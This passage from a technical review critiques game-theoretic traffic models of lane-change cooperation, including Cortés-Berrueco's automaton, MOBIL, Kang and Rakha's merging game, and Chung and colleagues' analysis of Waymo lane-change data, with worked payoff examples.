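| Mobility index | natural variant | lowest in indirect reciprocity with q = 1 |
| Emergency braking caused by lane changes | fewer cases in indirect reciprocity with q = 1 | more cases in the natural variant |

Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues attribute the low flow to how drivers use space. Cooperators create gaps by holding back, and defectors fill them. Much of the road stays empty if nearly everyone holds back, but a small obstacle quickly causes a jam if nobody does. At 50 vehicles per kilometre, both lanes were jammed under indirect reciprocity with q = 1. In the unmodified automaton only the left lane was jammed, and in the natural variant both lanes were on the border between synchronized flow and a jam.

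The safety result is expected, because the rules stop cooperators from changing lanes when the follower would have to brake. The model has no collisions, so it uses emergency braking as a substitute. This is reasonable, but it can't show how many crashes the extra gaps would prevent, or whether preventing them would be worth the lost flow.

### The mobility index

The unmodified automaton had the highest flow on the ring, so its drivers must also have been the fastest on average. Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues still conclude that learning optimizes mobility, because the natural variant scored highest on an index they devised.

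The index assumes that each driver has to travel 1.2 kilometres within 500 seconds. If e seconds have passed, d metres remain and the car is moving at v metres per second, the index is

tanh(2.5 × (500 − e − d/v) / 500).

It is close to 1 if, at the current speed, the driver would arrive very early, 0 if exactly on time, and close to −1 if very late. At the start of a trip, it has the following values.

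| Speed | Time needed | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 9 km/h | 480 s | 0.10 |
| 18 km/h | 240 s | 0.86 |
| 36 km/h | 120 s | 0.96 |
| 108 km/h | 40 s | 0.98 |

A car can meet the deadline by averaging only 8.6 km/h. Tripling the speed from 36 to 108 km/h raises the index by only 0.02, while doubling it from 9 to 18 km/h raises it by 0.76. The index therefore mainly reflects how often cars move very slowly.

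It also gives a higher average score when cars drive at similar speeds. Two cars that have just set out at 36 km/h score 0.96 on average. If one drives at 18 km/h and the other at 54 km/h, their average speed is the same, but their average score is 0.92. This could be why the natural variant scored well without having the highest flow. At 40 to 50 vehicles per kilometre, its speeds varied about half as much as under indirect reciprocity with q = 1. Testing this explanation would require the speed variation for the unmodified automaton, which Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues don't give.

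Stationary cars need a separate formula because d/v would divide by zero. The article's formula multiplies the share of time left by the share of distance left, then takes tanh of 2.25 times the product. A car stopped at the start of its trip then scores 0.98, the same as one driving at 108 km/h. The accompanying text instead describes a calculation that uses the share of distance already covered, which would give this car a score of 0. In dense traffic, where many cars stop, the ranking of the variants could depend on which version the program used.

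Driving is less tiring and probably safer when speeds are even. But "optimize mobility" suggests that drivers reach their destinations sooner, and by that standard the unmodified automaton did better.

### Do drivers cooperate to avoid hard braking?

Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues give two reasons why selfish learners would cooperate in synchronized flow. One is that lane changes are common and the cars are close enough for one driver's braking to make many others brake. Synchronized flow falls between light traffic, where drivers have enough room to ignore each other, and jams, where there are few gaps to move into.

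This explains why driving style matters most in synchronized flow, but not why learning should favour the considerate style. The drivers further back are not part of the game, so their losses don't affect the lane changer's payoff. Those losses can be considerable on real roads. Ji and colleagues cite a finding that a single optional lane change delays four or five surrounding vehicles, with effects lasting up to 12 or 13 seconds. The payoff covers only two drivers over one second, so it omits most of this delay.

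The other reason is that a follower who cooperates loses at most 2.5 m/s, while one who defects, according to Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues, may have to brake by 5 m/s in trying to keep the other car out. Drivers would therefore learn to prefer the milder braking.

The learning rule can produce such a preference, but only if emergency braking is common. Suppose a cooperating follower always loses 2.5 m/s, while a defecting one loses 5 m/s in a share h of encounters and nothing in the rest. By the formula for the average change in p, cooperation then grows only if h exceeds one half. If the cooperating follower has to brake in only half of encounters and otherwise loses nothing, h must still exceed one third.

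The published rules make such high values unlikely. Even a defecting lane changer moves over only if the follower has room to brake normally. If a defecting follower has closed the gap too far for that, the lane changer stays put and the follower loses no speed by refusing. When a car does move in, the follower may still have to brake hard a moment later if that car brakes too. Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues recorded emergency braking after lane changes, but they don't report how often cooperating and defecting followers had to do it. They say the probabilities of the different payoffs could reveal why drivers cooperate, and leave this to future work.

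Signalling may be a better explanation. Cooperating followers help only those lane changers who signal. This help is most useful when gaps are slightly too short, as they often are in synchronized flow. Cooperating would then have a higher payoff when others cooperate, as in a Stag Hunt. However, a cooperating lane changer also needs a longer gap. Running the model without signals, or with defectors signalling too, would show how much of the cooperation depends on signalling.

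These explanations are hard to separate because each driver in the model has a single probability, p, for both roles. A driver who learns to make room as a follower automatically becomes more cautious as a lane changer. The share of cooperators therefore shows only the combined effect, as it does when payoffs are averaged over the two roles. Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues acknowledge that people may have different attitudes in different situations, but they mean situations other than lane changing. Giving each driver a separate probability for each role would be a small change to the program.

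### No data on how often drivers cooperate

Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues had no figures for how often real drivers cooperate, which they expect to vary between cities, so they tried a range of values. This shows how the model behaves, but the results can't confirm or refute the predicted rise in synchronized flow. The unmodified automaton is based on observations of how people drive, but the behaviours added to it are not. Ji and colleagues list the work among studies tested only in simulation, along with their own pricing scheme and Iwamura and Tanimoto's model.

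Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues do not claim that their drivers are realistic. Their model road has only two lanes and no ramps, and they expect people to drive differently near an entrance or exit than on a straight stretch. Cortés-Berrueco later added ramps to model a troublesome junction in Mexico City. However, more data about roads would not settle what the two strategies mean. Chung and colleagues object that the results depend heavily on the lane-changing rules assumed for each strategy.

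## How do the payoffs and the driver model decide the result?

Cooperation has opposite effects in Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues' model and Tanimoto and colleagues' model, and comparing the two helps in judging Chung and colleagues' objection. On Tanimoto and colleagues' two-lane ring, flow at a density of 0.211 cars per cell was highest when every driver cooperated. In Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues' model, flow in the synchronized phase was lowest in the variants with the most cooperation.

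### Why the two models disagree

Cooperators use road space differently in the two models. On the ring, they follow the car ahead as closely as defectors do. In Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues' model, they leave room for others, and some of that room stays empty.

The defectors differ even more. For example, a driver travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) may want to move in ahead of a car travelling at 22.5 m/s (81 km/h). If cells are 7.5 metres long and steps last one second, these speeds are two and three cells per step on the ring. The published rules would require the following gaps.

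| Lane changer | Gap required to the new follower |
|---|---|
| Defector on the ring | 7.5 metres |
| Defector in Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues' model | 35 metres |
| Cooperator in Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues' model | 47 metres |

A follower left with a gap of 7.5 metres has to slow down at once, and the cars behind it soon do the same, whereas normal braking is enough with a gap of 35 metres. Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues' rules therefore exclude the kind of lane change that disrupts traffic on the ring the most. Their unmodified automaton, which had the highest flow, uses the 35-metre gap for every lane change, so its drivers would all be defectors by that criterion.

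In both models, unused gaps are a drawback. In jams on the ring, lane changes increase flow by filling them, and in Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues' model, such gaps make cooperation disadvantageous.

An and Tanimoto (2018), in *Improvement of traffic flux introduction with a new lane-change protocol*, come closer to a controlled experiment. They kept the ring's rules for driving forward, added a third lane and compared two kinds of defector. Ordinary defectors change lanes whenever the usual conditions allow it. Informed defectors also take account of the density of traffic over the next 50 metres, which an information system could tell them. (The printed formula requires the same density to be above 0.26 and below 0.16, so the two limits presumably refer to the driver's own lane and the neighbouring one.)

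At a density of 0.2, An and Tanimoto found a Prisoner's Dilemma with either kind of defector, but informed defectors reduced flow less. How much defection reduces flow thus depends on the lane-changing rule, even if the labels and the rules for driving forward stay the same. Iwamura and Tanimoto's simulations showed that giving the follower a choice can also change the type of game.

The rules for driving forward also affect the result. In *Social dilemma in traffic with heterogeneous drivers*, the dilemma appears only if random braking is rare, and Zhang and Zhang's dilemma at a crossing disappears when the top speed falls from five cells per step to one. To separate the effect of these rules from that of the definition of cooperation, researchers could run both definitions on both automata. If Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues' cooperators still lowered flow on the ring, the definition would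 be responsible.

### A worked example

The payoffs can affect the result as much as the road does. The following example uses the speed changes from Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues' model but simplifies the drivers' behaviour. A lane changer who gets in gains 2.5 m/s. A defecting lane changer always gets in, but a cooperating one gets in only if the follower makes room.

| Lane changer | Follower | What happens | Lane changer's payoff | Follower's payoff |
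|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | the follower makes room | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| cooperates | defects | no lane change | 0 | 0 |
| defects | cooperates | the follower makes room | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| defects | defects | the lane changer forces its way in | 2.5 | −5 |

If every driver spends half the time in each role and uses the same strategy in both, the average payoffs are

R = (2.5 − 2.5)/2 = 0

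S = (0 − 2.5)/2 = −1.25

T = (2.5 + 0)/2 = 1.25

P = (2.5 − 5)/2 = −1.25.

Defecting yields 1.25 more than cooperating against a cooperator and the same against a defector. In the replicator equation's notation, f<sub>C</sub> − f<sub>D</sub> = −1.25x, so cooperation dies out, though more and more slowly as cooperators become rare. Drivers end up with a payoff of −1.25 instead of the 0 they would get if everybody cooperated.

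**Adding the risk of a crash.** Emergency braking can end in a collision, so let it cost the follower a further k. P falls to −1.25 − k/2, and cooperating becomes the better choice against a defector. The two strategies do equally well when

1.25x = (1 − x)k/2, or x = k/(k + 2.5).

This is a stable mix, as in Chicken. If k is 2.5, half of the drivers cooperate and the average payoff is −0.625. If k is 10, 80% cooperate and the average is −0.25. Drivers are better off when the penalty for emergency braking is larger, because such braking then happens in 4% of encounters instead of 25%.

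A crash would also hurt the lane changer. If it lowers each driver's payoff by k, the share of drivers who cooperate becomes k/(k + 1.25). With k = 2.5, that share is two thirds instead of half.

**Replacing emergency braking with normal braking.** If a follower who refuses to make room loses only 2.5 when a defector moves in, P rises to 0. Defecting yields 1.25 more than cooperating against both cooperators and defectors, so it takes over, but because R and P are equal, nobody is worse off than under full cooperation. This version is closer to Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues' published rules than the original is.

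**Adding a delay.** The last variant keeps normal braking, but each driver also loses e for every partner who defects, perhaps because pushy driving makes the traffic less steady. S becomes −1.25 − e and P becomes −e. For any positive e, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and drivers end up e worse off than under full cooperation. The delay affects cooperators and defectors equally, so f<sub>C</sub> − f<sub>D</sub> is still −1.25. The share of cooperators would therefore fall along the same curve as without the delay, so that curve can't show whether defection harms anyone.

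| Version | R | S | T | P | Type of game | Final share of cooperators | Final average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| emergency braking | 0 | −1.25 | 1.25 | −1.25 | between Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken | 0% | −1.25 |
| emergency braking, k = 2.5 | 0 | −1.25 | 1.25 | −2.5 | Chicken | 50% | −0.625 |
| normal braking | 0 | −1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | no dilemma | 0% | 0 |
| normal braking, e = 1 | 0 | −2.25 | 1.25 | −1 | Prisoner's Dilemma | 0% | −1 |

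(Like the earlier Chicken example, this one just misses the third condition for a social dilemma.)

A general formula shows why the results change so easily. Let g be the gain of a lane changer who gets in, w the loss of a follower who makes way, and h the loss of a follower who refuses and is cut off. Without the delay e,

greed: T − R = w/2

fear: P − S = (g + w − h)/2

benefit of mutual cooperation: R − P = (h − w)/2.

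In the original version, h equals g + w, so there is no fear. If h is slightly larger, the payoffs are ordered as in Chicken and some cooperation survives. If h is slightly smaller, they are ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma and no cooperation survives.

### Which gains and losses to count

The values of g, w and h depend on how much time a payoff covers. Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues use one second. Chung and colleagues use recordings from five seconds before each lane change to five seconds after it. In *Empirical study of lane-changing behavior on three Chinese freeways*, Guo, Wu and Zhu (2018) observed in traffic videos that a lane change affected nearby traffic for about 15 to 30 seconds, longer than either period. The effect grew quickly and faded slowly.

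A longer period can also include more of the lane changer's gain. In the version with k = 2.5, half of the drivers cooperate. Suppose the follower soon recovers but the lane changer stays in a faster lane, so that g counts as 6 over the longer period instead of 2.5. Fear is then (6 + 2.5 − 7.5)/2 = 0.5. Measuring the same driving over a longer period has turned the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperation dies out.

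Comfort and safety can have opposite effects, because discomfort discourages making way while the risk of a crash discourages refusing. If any braking, gentle or hard, carries an extra discomfort penalty c, w and h both rise by c. Greed increases but fear does not change, and the stable mix moves from k/(k + 2.5) to k/(k + 2.5 + c). With k and c both at 2.5, a third of drivers cooperate instead of half. A model that combines discomfort and crash risk in one penalty for braking could produce either effect, depending on how steeply the penalty rises with braking force.

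The two roles may also need different payoffs. *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model* (Kang and Rakha, 2020) reviews a merging model by Liu and colleagues in which the lane changer tries to minimize its time in the acceleration lane, while the follower tries to keep a steady speed. Averaging the two roles' payoffs then requires deciding how much a second of waiting counts relative to a change of speed.

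Drivers further back are the hardest to include in the payoffs. *Analyzing the delays of target lane vehicles caused by vehicle lane-changing operation* finds that on urban expressways running at 80% to 90% of capacity, a lane change delays the vehicles behind it by 3.9 to 9.5 seconds. A driver who speeds up from 20 to 22.5 m/s has to keep the higher speed for about half a minute to save 3.9 seconds. The study concludes that lane changes should be banned in such traffic, but this would follow only if the delays outweighed the time saved by the lane changer and by drivers in the original lane.

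If such delays fall equally on cooperators and defectors, they work like e in the example and don't affect which habit spreads. A cost changes the result only if it falls on the driver who caused it. In the version with normal braking, charging defectors more than 1.25 per encounter would make cooperation take over.

### The same payoffs with different learning

The crash cost k helps cooperation only if drivers respond to the size of their losses. Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues' drivers respond only to whether a payoff is better or worse than the last one. To apply their rule to the original version of the example, suppose that each driver cooperates with probability x, has a random role in each encounter and receives payoffs that are independent of each other. Comparing every possible payoff from cooperating with every possible payoff from defecting gives

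Pr(cooperating is better) − Pr(defecting is better) = −x(2 − x)/4.

This is negative whenever x is above zero, so drivers become less cooperative until their probability of cooperating reaches the lowest value the model allows. The formula does not contain k. A follower who is cut off learns as much from losing 5 as from losing 500, because both are worse than the 2.5 lost by making way. The same drivers would reach a stable mix under replicator dynamics.

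The delay e, by contrast, makes no difference in a mixed population but can affect the result on a grid. In the version with normal braking, a cooperator gives up 1.25 and benefits its partner by 1.25 + e. If each driver has four neighbours and payoffs influence copying only weakly, McAvoy and Hauert's two thresholds for the ratio of benefit to cost imply that cooperation would spread if e were above 3.75 under one updating rule and above 6.25 under the other.

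If a simulation stops after a fixed number of steps, an effect of noise on speed can be mistaken for an effect on the final outcome. Under the Fermi rule in a large mixed population, a payoff difference of 1.25 changes the share of cooperators 2.7 times as fast when the noise, K, is 1 as when it is 3. Chung and colleagues compared K = 1, 2 and 3 after 200 steps and found less cooperation when there was more noise. Part of the difference may be that cooperation had not finished spreading, although on their grid noise could also affect the level at which it settles.

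Separating the roles changes the result in the original version of the example. Lane changers never do worse by pushing in, so pushing in gradually spreads among them. Once more than half of them push in, followers do better by making way, and eventually all of them make way. Every lane changer then gets in without emergency braking, and the average payoff is 0, the same as if everybody cooperated. The loss of 1.25 in the averaged game arises because a driver who learns to push in must also learn to refuse to make way for others.

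### MOBIL and the politeness factor

A widely used lane-changing model called MOBIL, for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes", treats consideration as a matter of degree. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing published it in 2007. *Automating Traffic Model Enhancement with AI Research Agent* (2024) gives its condition for changing lanes, which in slightly different notation is

Δa<sub>c</sub> + p(Δa<sub>n</sub> + Δa<sub>o</sub>) > a<sub>th</sub>.

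Each Δa is how much the lane change would raise a car's acceleration. The letter c stands for the lane changer, n for the new follower and o for the old follower, who stays in the original lane. The threshold a<sub>th</sub> prevents lane changes for a trivial advantage. A separate safety condition limits how hard the new follower would have to brake.

The politeness factor p is the weight the driver gives to the two followers. (It is unrelated to the probability p in Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues' model.) A driver with p = 0 is selfish, and one with p = 1 cares as much about each follower as about themselves. *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) also allows negative values, which represent aggressiveness. Typically, p is between 0 and 0.5 and the threshold is 0.2 m/s².

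Suppose a lane change would raise the driver's acceleration by 1 m/s², lower the new follower's by 1.5 and raise the old follower's by 0.5. The left side of the condition is then 1 − p, so the driver changes lanes if p is below 0.8. If the driver would instead lose 0.2, the old follower would gain 1 and the new follower would be unaffected, the left side is p − 0.2, and the driver changes lanes only if p is above 0.4. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* (2009) describes this second case as a "pushy" driver inducing a slower one to get out of the way. Greater politeness can therefore mean more lane changes or fewer. On Tanimoto and colleagues' ring, however, a driver who makes way like this would be a defector.

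In MOBIL the weight on other drivers affects decisions, while in Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues' kin-selection variant a similar weight, r, affects the payoffs that drivers learn from. In the original version of the worked example, r leads to a stable mix in which a fraction 2r/(1 + r) of drivers cooperate, or two thirds if r is 0.5. With normal braking, cooperation still dies out for any r below 1, because the follower loses exactly as much as the lane changer gains, and drivers who care even slightly more about themselves than about others therefore prefer to defect.

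MOBIL's politeness factor, p, would let researchers set how polite drivers are separately from how their payoffs are defined. They could give two groups of drivers different values of p and then measure each group's travel time, braking and crashes. If the more polite group did worse on one measure but not on another, the result would depend on which measure was chosen as the payoff.

MOBIL still depends on the driver model, because that model calculates the accelerations. It also considers only two followers at a single moment, and neither has a decision to make. The right value of p is also hard to find. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) uses standard MOBIL settings because lane changes are too rare in highD, a set of German motorway recordings, to estimate the settings reliably.

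### Payoffs without units

In their earlier models of merging from a slip road, Kang and Rakha used payoffs that combined quantities with different units. They later replaced these with unitless numbers, because the game can have a trivial solution if such quantities are correlated.

In their game, the lane changer can merge now, wait for the follower to pass or overtake the car ahead and merge in front of it. The follower can yield or block. The safety of a gap depends on two times. Time to collision is how long the cars would take to touch at their present speeds, and headway is how long the rear car needs to cover the distance to the front one. If the rear car is faster, the safety score is

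½[tanh(time to collision/t − 1) + tanh(headway/t − 1)],

where t is three seconds, or the time left until the end of the acceleration lane if that is shorter. If the rear car is not faster, the first tanh is replaced by 1. With t = 3 seconds and a headway of 1.5 seconds, the score is 0.27 if the cars are not getting closer and −0.23 if they would collide in three seconds. The lane changer has another payoff for merging, which rises from 0 towards 1 as the acceleration lane runs out.

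These scores are comparable, but combining them still requires weights. Kang and Rakha estimated the weights from 685 observations on a Los Angeles freeway in 2005 and tested the model on 819 others. It predicted 88% of the drivers' choices correctly, compared with 76% for their earlier payoffs.

Other versions of the model accumulate payoffs during an encounter, so that drivers don't keep changing their minds. In each step, a factor δ multiplies the weight given to new payoffs. Three of these versions were almost equally accurate but had very different payoffs for a lane changer who merges while the follower yields.

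| δ | Accuracy on new observations | Constant | Weight on safety | Weight on running out of lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 86.3% | −1.77 | 9.20 | 5.16 |
| 1.4 | 86.9% | 7.08 | 27.34 | 97.08 |
| 1.6 | 86.5% | 7.11 | 8.38 | 2.75 |

Safety has the larger weight in two versions and by far the smaller one in the third. Accurate predictions therefore do not show that the payoffs are right. A driver's choice shows which option was better for that driver but not by how much, and an evolutionary model requires the size of that difference. Kang and Rakha also warn that some combinations of choices were far more common than others in their data. A model can predict many of the common cases correctly without describing the rare conflicts well, and those conflicts determine P.

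Their labels also differ from those in the other models. A lane changer who waits while the follower blocks counts as cooperating because the two drivers' plans fit together, whereas in the worked example that follower is a defector.

### Checks that would expose a fragile result

Researchers usually test the parts of a model that are easiest to vary. Chung and colleagues varied the number of neighbours, the noise, the share of automated vehicles and how often vehicles changed places on the grid. These all affect how strategies spread, but not how the researchers divided drivers into two groups or which period they recorded. Cortés-Berrueco and colleagues varied the length of the road, the initial share of cooperators and the payoffs, but not the gaps that define cooperating and defecting.

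The gap that cooperators require would be a good assumption to vary first. If they required 40 metres instead of the 47 in the earlier example, they would leave less space unused, and most followers would still not have to brake. Running the model with a range of gaps would show whether cooperation itself lowers flow or only a very cautious form of it does.

Researchers could calculate the payoff values at which the game changes type, instead of reporting one type. In the worked example, the boundary between Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken is h = g + w. A result is fragile if plausible values of g, h and w fall on both sides of this boundary. Researchers should repeat the calculation with one-second and 30-second payoffs, with and without crash costs, and with separate strategies for the two roles.

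Researchers should test the drivers' learning rule separately. They should run each simulation until the share of cooperators stops changing, and start some runs with almost no cooperators and others with almost no defectors. Comparing a learning rule that responds to the size of a loss with one that responds only to whether a payoff is better or worse would show whether rare, severe losses are what sustains cooperation.

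The strength of a dilemma also depends on how researchers measure it. Iwamura and Tanimoto measure it in two ways, dividing the flow lost at equilibrium either by the highest flow or by the difference between the highest and lowest flow. If flow varies only between 0.80 and 0.85 cars per step and drivers end up at 0.80, the loss is 6% on the first measure and 100% on the second.

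## What do payoffs estimated from recorded driving show?

In the models described so far, researchers chose the payoffs. Chung and colleagues instead inferred them from 7,636 lane changes that Waymo's automated cars recorded in American cities. They report that few lane changes are social dilemmas, and that cooperation spreads among both human drivers and automated vehicles. Both conclusions depend on parts of the payoffs that cannot be inferred from drivers' choices.

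### Sorting drivers into two groups

The recordings come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of 20-second clips. Each clip gives, ten times a second, the positions of a Waymo car and the vehicles its sensors could detect. Chung and colleagues selected lane changes that happened away from junctions, at average speeds below 25 m/s (90 km/h), with one car ahead and another behind in the new lane.

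They then grouped lane changers by ten features and followers by four, using k-means clustering, an algorithm that divides cases into a chosen number of groups so that each case lies close to its group's average. These are some of the group averages.

| | Cooperative group | Defective group |
|---|---|---|
| **Lane changers** | | |
| Duration of the lane change | 4.6 s | 3.6 s |
| Angle at which the car crosses the line | 4.1° | 6.3° |
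| Strongest sideways acceleration | 0.99 m/s² | 1.47 m/s² |
| Speed gain | −0.2 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| **Followers** | | |
| Strongest braking | 3.0 m/s² | 1.2 m/s² |
| Strongest acceleration | 0.7 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |
| Speed gain | −5.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |

Speed gain is the average speed after the lane change minus the average speed before it.

Automated vehicles (AVs), all of them Waymo cars, were in the cooperative group more often than human-driven vehicles (HDVs).

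| | AVs | HDVs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative as lane changers | 69.0% | 57.9% |
| Cooperative as followers | 33.1% | 26.1% |

Human drivers also counted as cooperative more often when the other car was a Waymo. Based on the counts in the paper, the share of human lane changers who counted as cooperative was 61% with a Waymo and 57% otherwise. For human followers, the shares were 32% and 25%.

### Forced braking and red lights

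The algorithm can place a follower in the cooperative group even if the driver did nothing considerate. If a car cuts in sharply, the driver behind has to brake and loses speed, as followers in the cooperative group typically do. A driver who left a long gap in advance may not need to brake, and can be placed in the defective group. Chung and colleagues interpret the braking as making space for the lane changer, but none of the four features separates voluntary braking from forced braking. They also report a statistical test in which the groups differ significantly, but the algorithm formed the groups to differ on those features, so this result was expected and doesn't support calling them cooperative and defective.

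The labels may partly describe the traffic rather than the drivers. Only 21% of followers were cooperative behind an aggressive lane changer, compared with 32% behind a gentle one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if sharp merging were the main reason followers brake. One possible reason is that city traffic speeds up together after a green light and slows down together before a red one. Both drivers would then look like defectors when they gain speed with the traffic and like cooperators when they slow down with it. The average cooperative follower lost 5 m/s (18 km/h), which seems more like approaching a queue than making room for one car.

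Researchers could test this by subtracting the speed change of nearby cars from each driver's own. They could also check whether the follower began braking before or after the lane changer started moving over. Kang and Rakha, who faced the same difficulty with their freeway data, reviewed all their cases and changed the labels that didn't seem to match what the drivers intended.

### Inferring payoffs from noisy choices

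Chung and colleagues estimate payoffs from the labels using quantal response equilibrium, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Players in this model usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and they make fewer mistakes when the difference in payoff between the options is larger. Each player also takes the other's mistakes into account.

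Let x be the probability that the lane changer cooperates in a particular event and y the probability that the follower does. With payoffs marked 1 for the lane changer and 2 for the follower, the equilibrium satisfies

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ<sub>1</sub>[y(R<sub>1</sub> − T<sub>1</sub>) + (1 − y)(S<sub>1</sub> − P<sub>1</sub>)]))

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ<sub>2</sub>[x(R<sub>2</sub> − T<sub>2</sub>) + (1 − x)(S<sub>2</sub> − P<sub>2</sub>)])).

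The square brackets contain the expected advantage of cooperating, and the rationality parameter λ sets how strongly a driver responds to that advantage. At λ = 0 drivers choose at random, and as λ grows they come close to always choosing the better option. Because x and y depend on each other, a computer recalculates them in turn until they stop changing.

The payoffs R, S and T differ from event to event. Each is a weighted sum of 11 measurements from just before the lane change, such as speeds and gaps, plus a constant. P is always zero. Each role has its own weights and λ in each of three types of encounter (an AV facing an HDV, an HDV facing an AV, and an HDV facing another HDV), which makes 216 weights and six values of λ. The fitting procedure maximizes the likelihood of the observed labels minus a small penalty for large weights.

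For one event between two human drivers, Chung and colleagues print the following payoffs.

| | R | S | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane changer | −0.030 | −0.140 | −0.433 | 0 |
| Follower | −1.963 | 2.077 | −1.939 | 0 |

With the estimated values of λ (1.23 for the lane changer and 1.87 for the follower), the formulas give a 59% chance that the lane changer cooperates and an 82% chance that the follower does. If drivers made no mistakes, the same payoffs would give equilibrium chances of 99% for the lane changer and 26% for the follower. Allowing for mistakes therefore has a large effect on the predictions.

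These payoffs are numbers chosen to make the labels likely, and are not measured in seconds or metres per second. The follower's S of 2.077 means that, facing a lane changer who was certain to defect, this follower would "cooperate" 98% of the time. If followers in such situations braked because they would otherwise have hit someone, the model treats braking they had to do as a preference for being cut off. Leibo and colleagues, whose approach Chung and colleagues adapted, did not have this problem because their players were computer programs with known rewards, which could be added up.

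### How well the model predicts

Chung and colleagues fitted the model to 70% of the events and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times. The model predicted 1,342 cooperating lane changers, against 1,347 observed, and 633 cooperating followers, against 631 observed. Matching these totals is a weak test, because a model with an adjustable constant for each role matches averages almost automatically.

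Predicting individual events was harder. The published figures imply that the model predicted the correct combination of labels about 53% of the time, whereas always predicting the most common combination (a cooperative lane changer and a defective follower) would be correct 40% of the time. The model did worst on encounters between an aggressive lane changer and a follower who braked, predicting only 27% of them correctly. These encounters are the most directly relevant to the lane changer's T and the follower's S.

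The paper also compares the model with a version that uses only constants, ignoring speeds and gaps. It reports a log-likelihood of −10,542 for that version and −7,521 for the full model, where values closer to zero mean a better fit. But the counts of each outcome imply that the version with constants should reach about −9,640. The published figure is close to the −10,586 that tossing a coin for every driver would produce. Measured against −9,640, the improvement in fit is about 22%, not 29%, which still shows that speeds and gaps help predict how drivers behave.

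### Dilemmas in 4% and 11% of events

The researchers next checked each event against the four conditions for a social dilemma, separately for the two drivers.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken | All dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane changers | 85 | 180 | 4 | 269 (4%) |
| Followers | 381 | 413 | 54 | 848 (11%) |

Only 33 events (0.4%) were dilemmas for both drivers at once, and all of them were between two human drivers. Both drivers faced a Stag Hunt in 17 of these events and a Prisoner's Dilemma in one. Social dilemmas would therefore be very rare in these data under the stricter test, which requires the conditions to hold for both players.

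### What drivers' choices can't reveal

In the two equilibrium formulas, the payoffs appear only as the differences R − T and S − P. These are greed and fear with the signs reversed, so choices carry information about both. (They reveal the two only as a weighted average. Separating them relies on the assumption that payoffs are weighted sums of the measurements, with the same weights in every event of a given type.)

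The formulas contain no comparison between R and P, even though R > P is the first condition for a social dilemma. A driver whose opponent cooperates chooses between R and T, and one whose opponent defects chooses between S and P, so no driver ever chooses between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

Setting P to zero doesn't solve this. It rules out adding the same number to all four payoffs, which would change nothing anyway, but a number can still be added to R and T alone without changing any predicted choice. The printed event shows how much depends on the number added to R and T.

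| Payoffs | R | S | T | P | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane changer, as published | −0.030 | −0.140 | −0.433 | 0 | no dilemma |
| Lane changer, 0.5 added to R and T | 0.470 | −0.140 | 0.067 | 0 | Stag Hunt |
| Follower, as published | −1.963 | 2.077 | −1.939 | 0 | no dilemma |
| Follower, 4.1 added to R and T | 2.137 | 2.077 | 2.161 | 0 | Chicken |

With either set of payoffs, the lane changer cooperates 59% of the time and the follower 82%, so no recording of drivers' choices in such events, however long, could show which set is right.

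Every event with greed or fear likewise becomes a dilemma if R and T are high enough and stops being one if they are low enough. Based on choices alone, the true share of dilemmas could be anywhere from zero to the share of events with greed or fear. Chung and colleagues plot greed and fear for every event but don't report the share with either, which would be the more informative number.

The penalty for large weights doesn't fully determine the weights in R and T. It is an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of all the weights and multiplies the total by 0.1. Suppose that, to fit the data, the weight of some measurement in R must exceed its weight in T by 0.6. The two weights could be 0.6 and 0, 0.3 and −0.3, or 0 and −0.6, and the penalty would be 0.06 in each case. The penalty does rule out larger weights with the same difference, such as 1.6 and 1.0.

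The remaining choices lead to very different results. If the whole difference goes into T for every measurement, R is zero in every event, so it equals P and there are no dilemmas. If the whole difference goes into R, T is always zero. R is then below zero, and so below P, whenever there is greed. This rules out Prisoner's Dilemmas and Chicken games, and every dilemma comes from fear alone. Both solutions fit the data exactly as well as the published one, and their penalties are no higher. Which solution the computer finds can depend on where its search begins.

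The data therefore support many other counts as well as they support 4% and 11%. Testing the model on new events can't reveal this, because the predictions are the same for all of them. Running the search from several starting points and counting the dilemmas each time would reveal it.

### The size of the payoffs

The formulas also contain λ and the payoffs only as a product, so if λ doubles and all the payoffs halve, drivers behave exactly as before. This does not affect the dilemma counts, because multiplying a driver's payoffs by a positive number does not change their order.

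Chung and colleagues estimate λ values between 1.2 and 2.3 and conclude that AVs generally behave more consistently than HDVs, although the highest value belongs to human followers facing an AV. Comparing λ alone can't show which group is more consistent, because a higher λ with proportionally smaller payoffs would describe the same behaviour. The comparison has to use the product of λ and the payoffs.

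The published values of λ are also puzzling, because the best solution under the stated formula would have all six at 10, the highest the program allowed. The penalty applies to the weights but not to λ, so raising λ and shrinking the weights in proportion always improves the score. The search may have stopped early because the penalty was so small that further improvements hardly mattered, or the program may have differed from the formula.

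### Cooperation on the grid

Chung and colleagues' evolutionary simulation starts with 42% of HDVs and 51% of AVs cooperating. These rates are the averages of the two roles in the recordings. The 400 vehicles play one randomly drawn event in each of 200 steps, and copy only neighbours of their own type, under the Fermi rule. The researchers ran every setting 20 times.

| What they varied | Values | Cooperation after 200 steps |
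|---|---|---|
| Distance at which vehicles count as neighbours | 1, 2 or 3 cells | rises with distance; complete in all 20 runs at 3 cells |
| Noise, K | 1, 2 or 3 | falls with noise |
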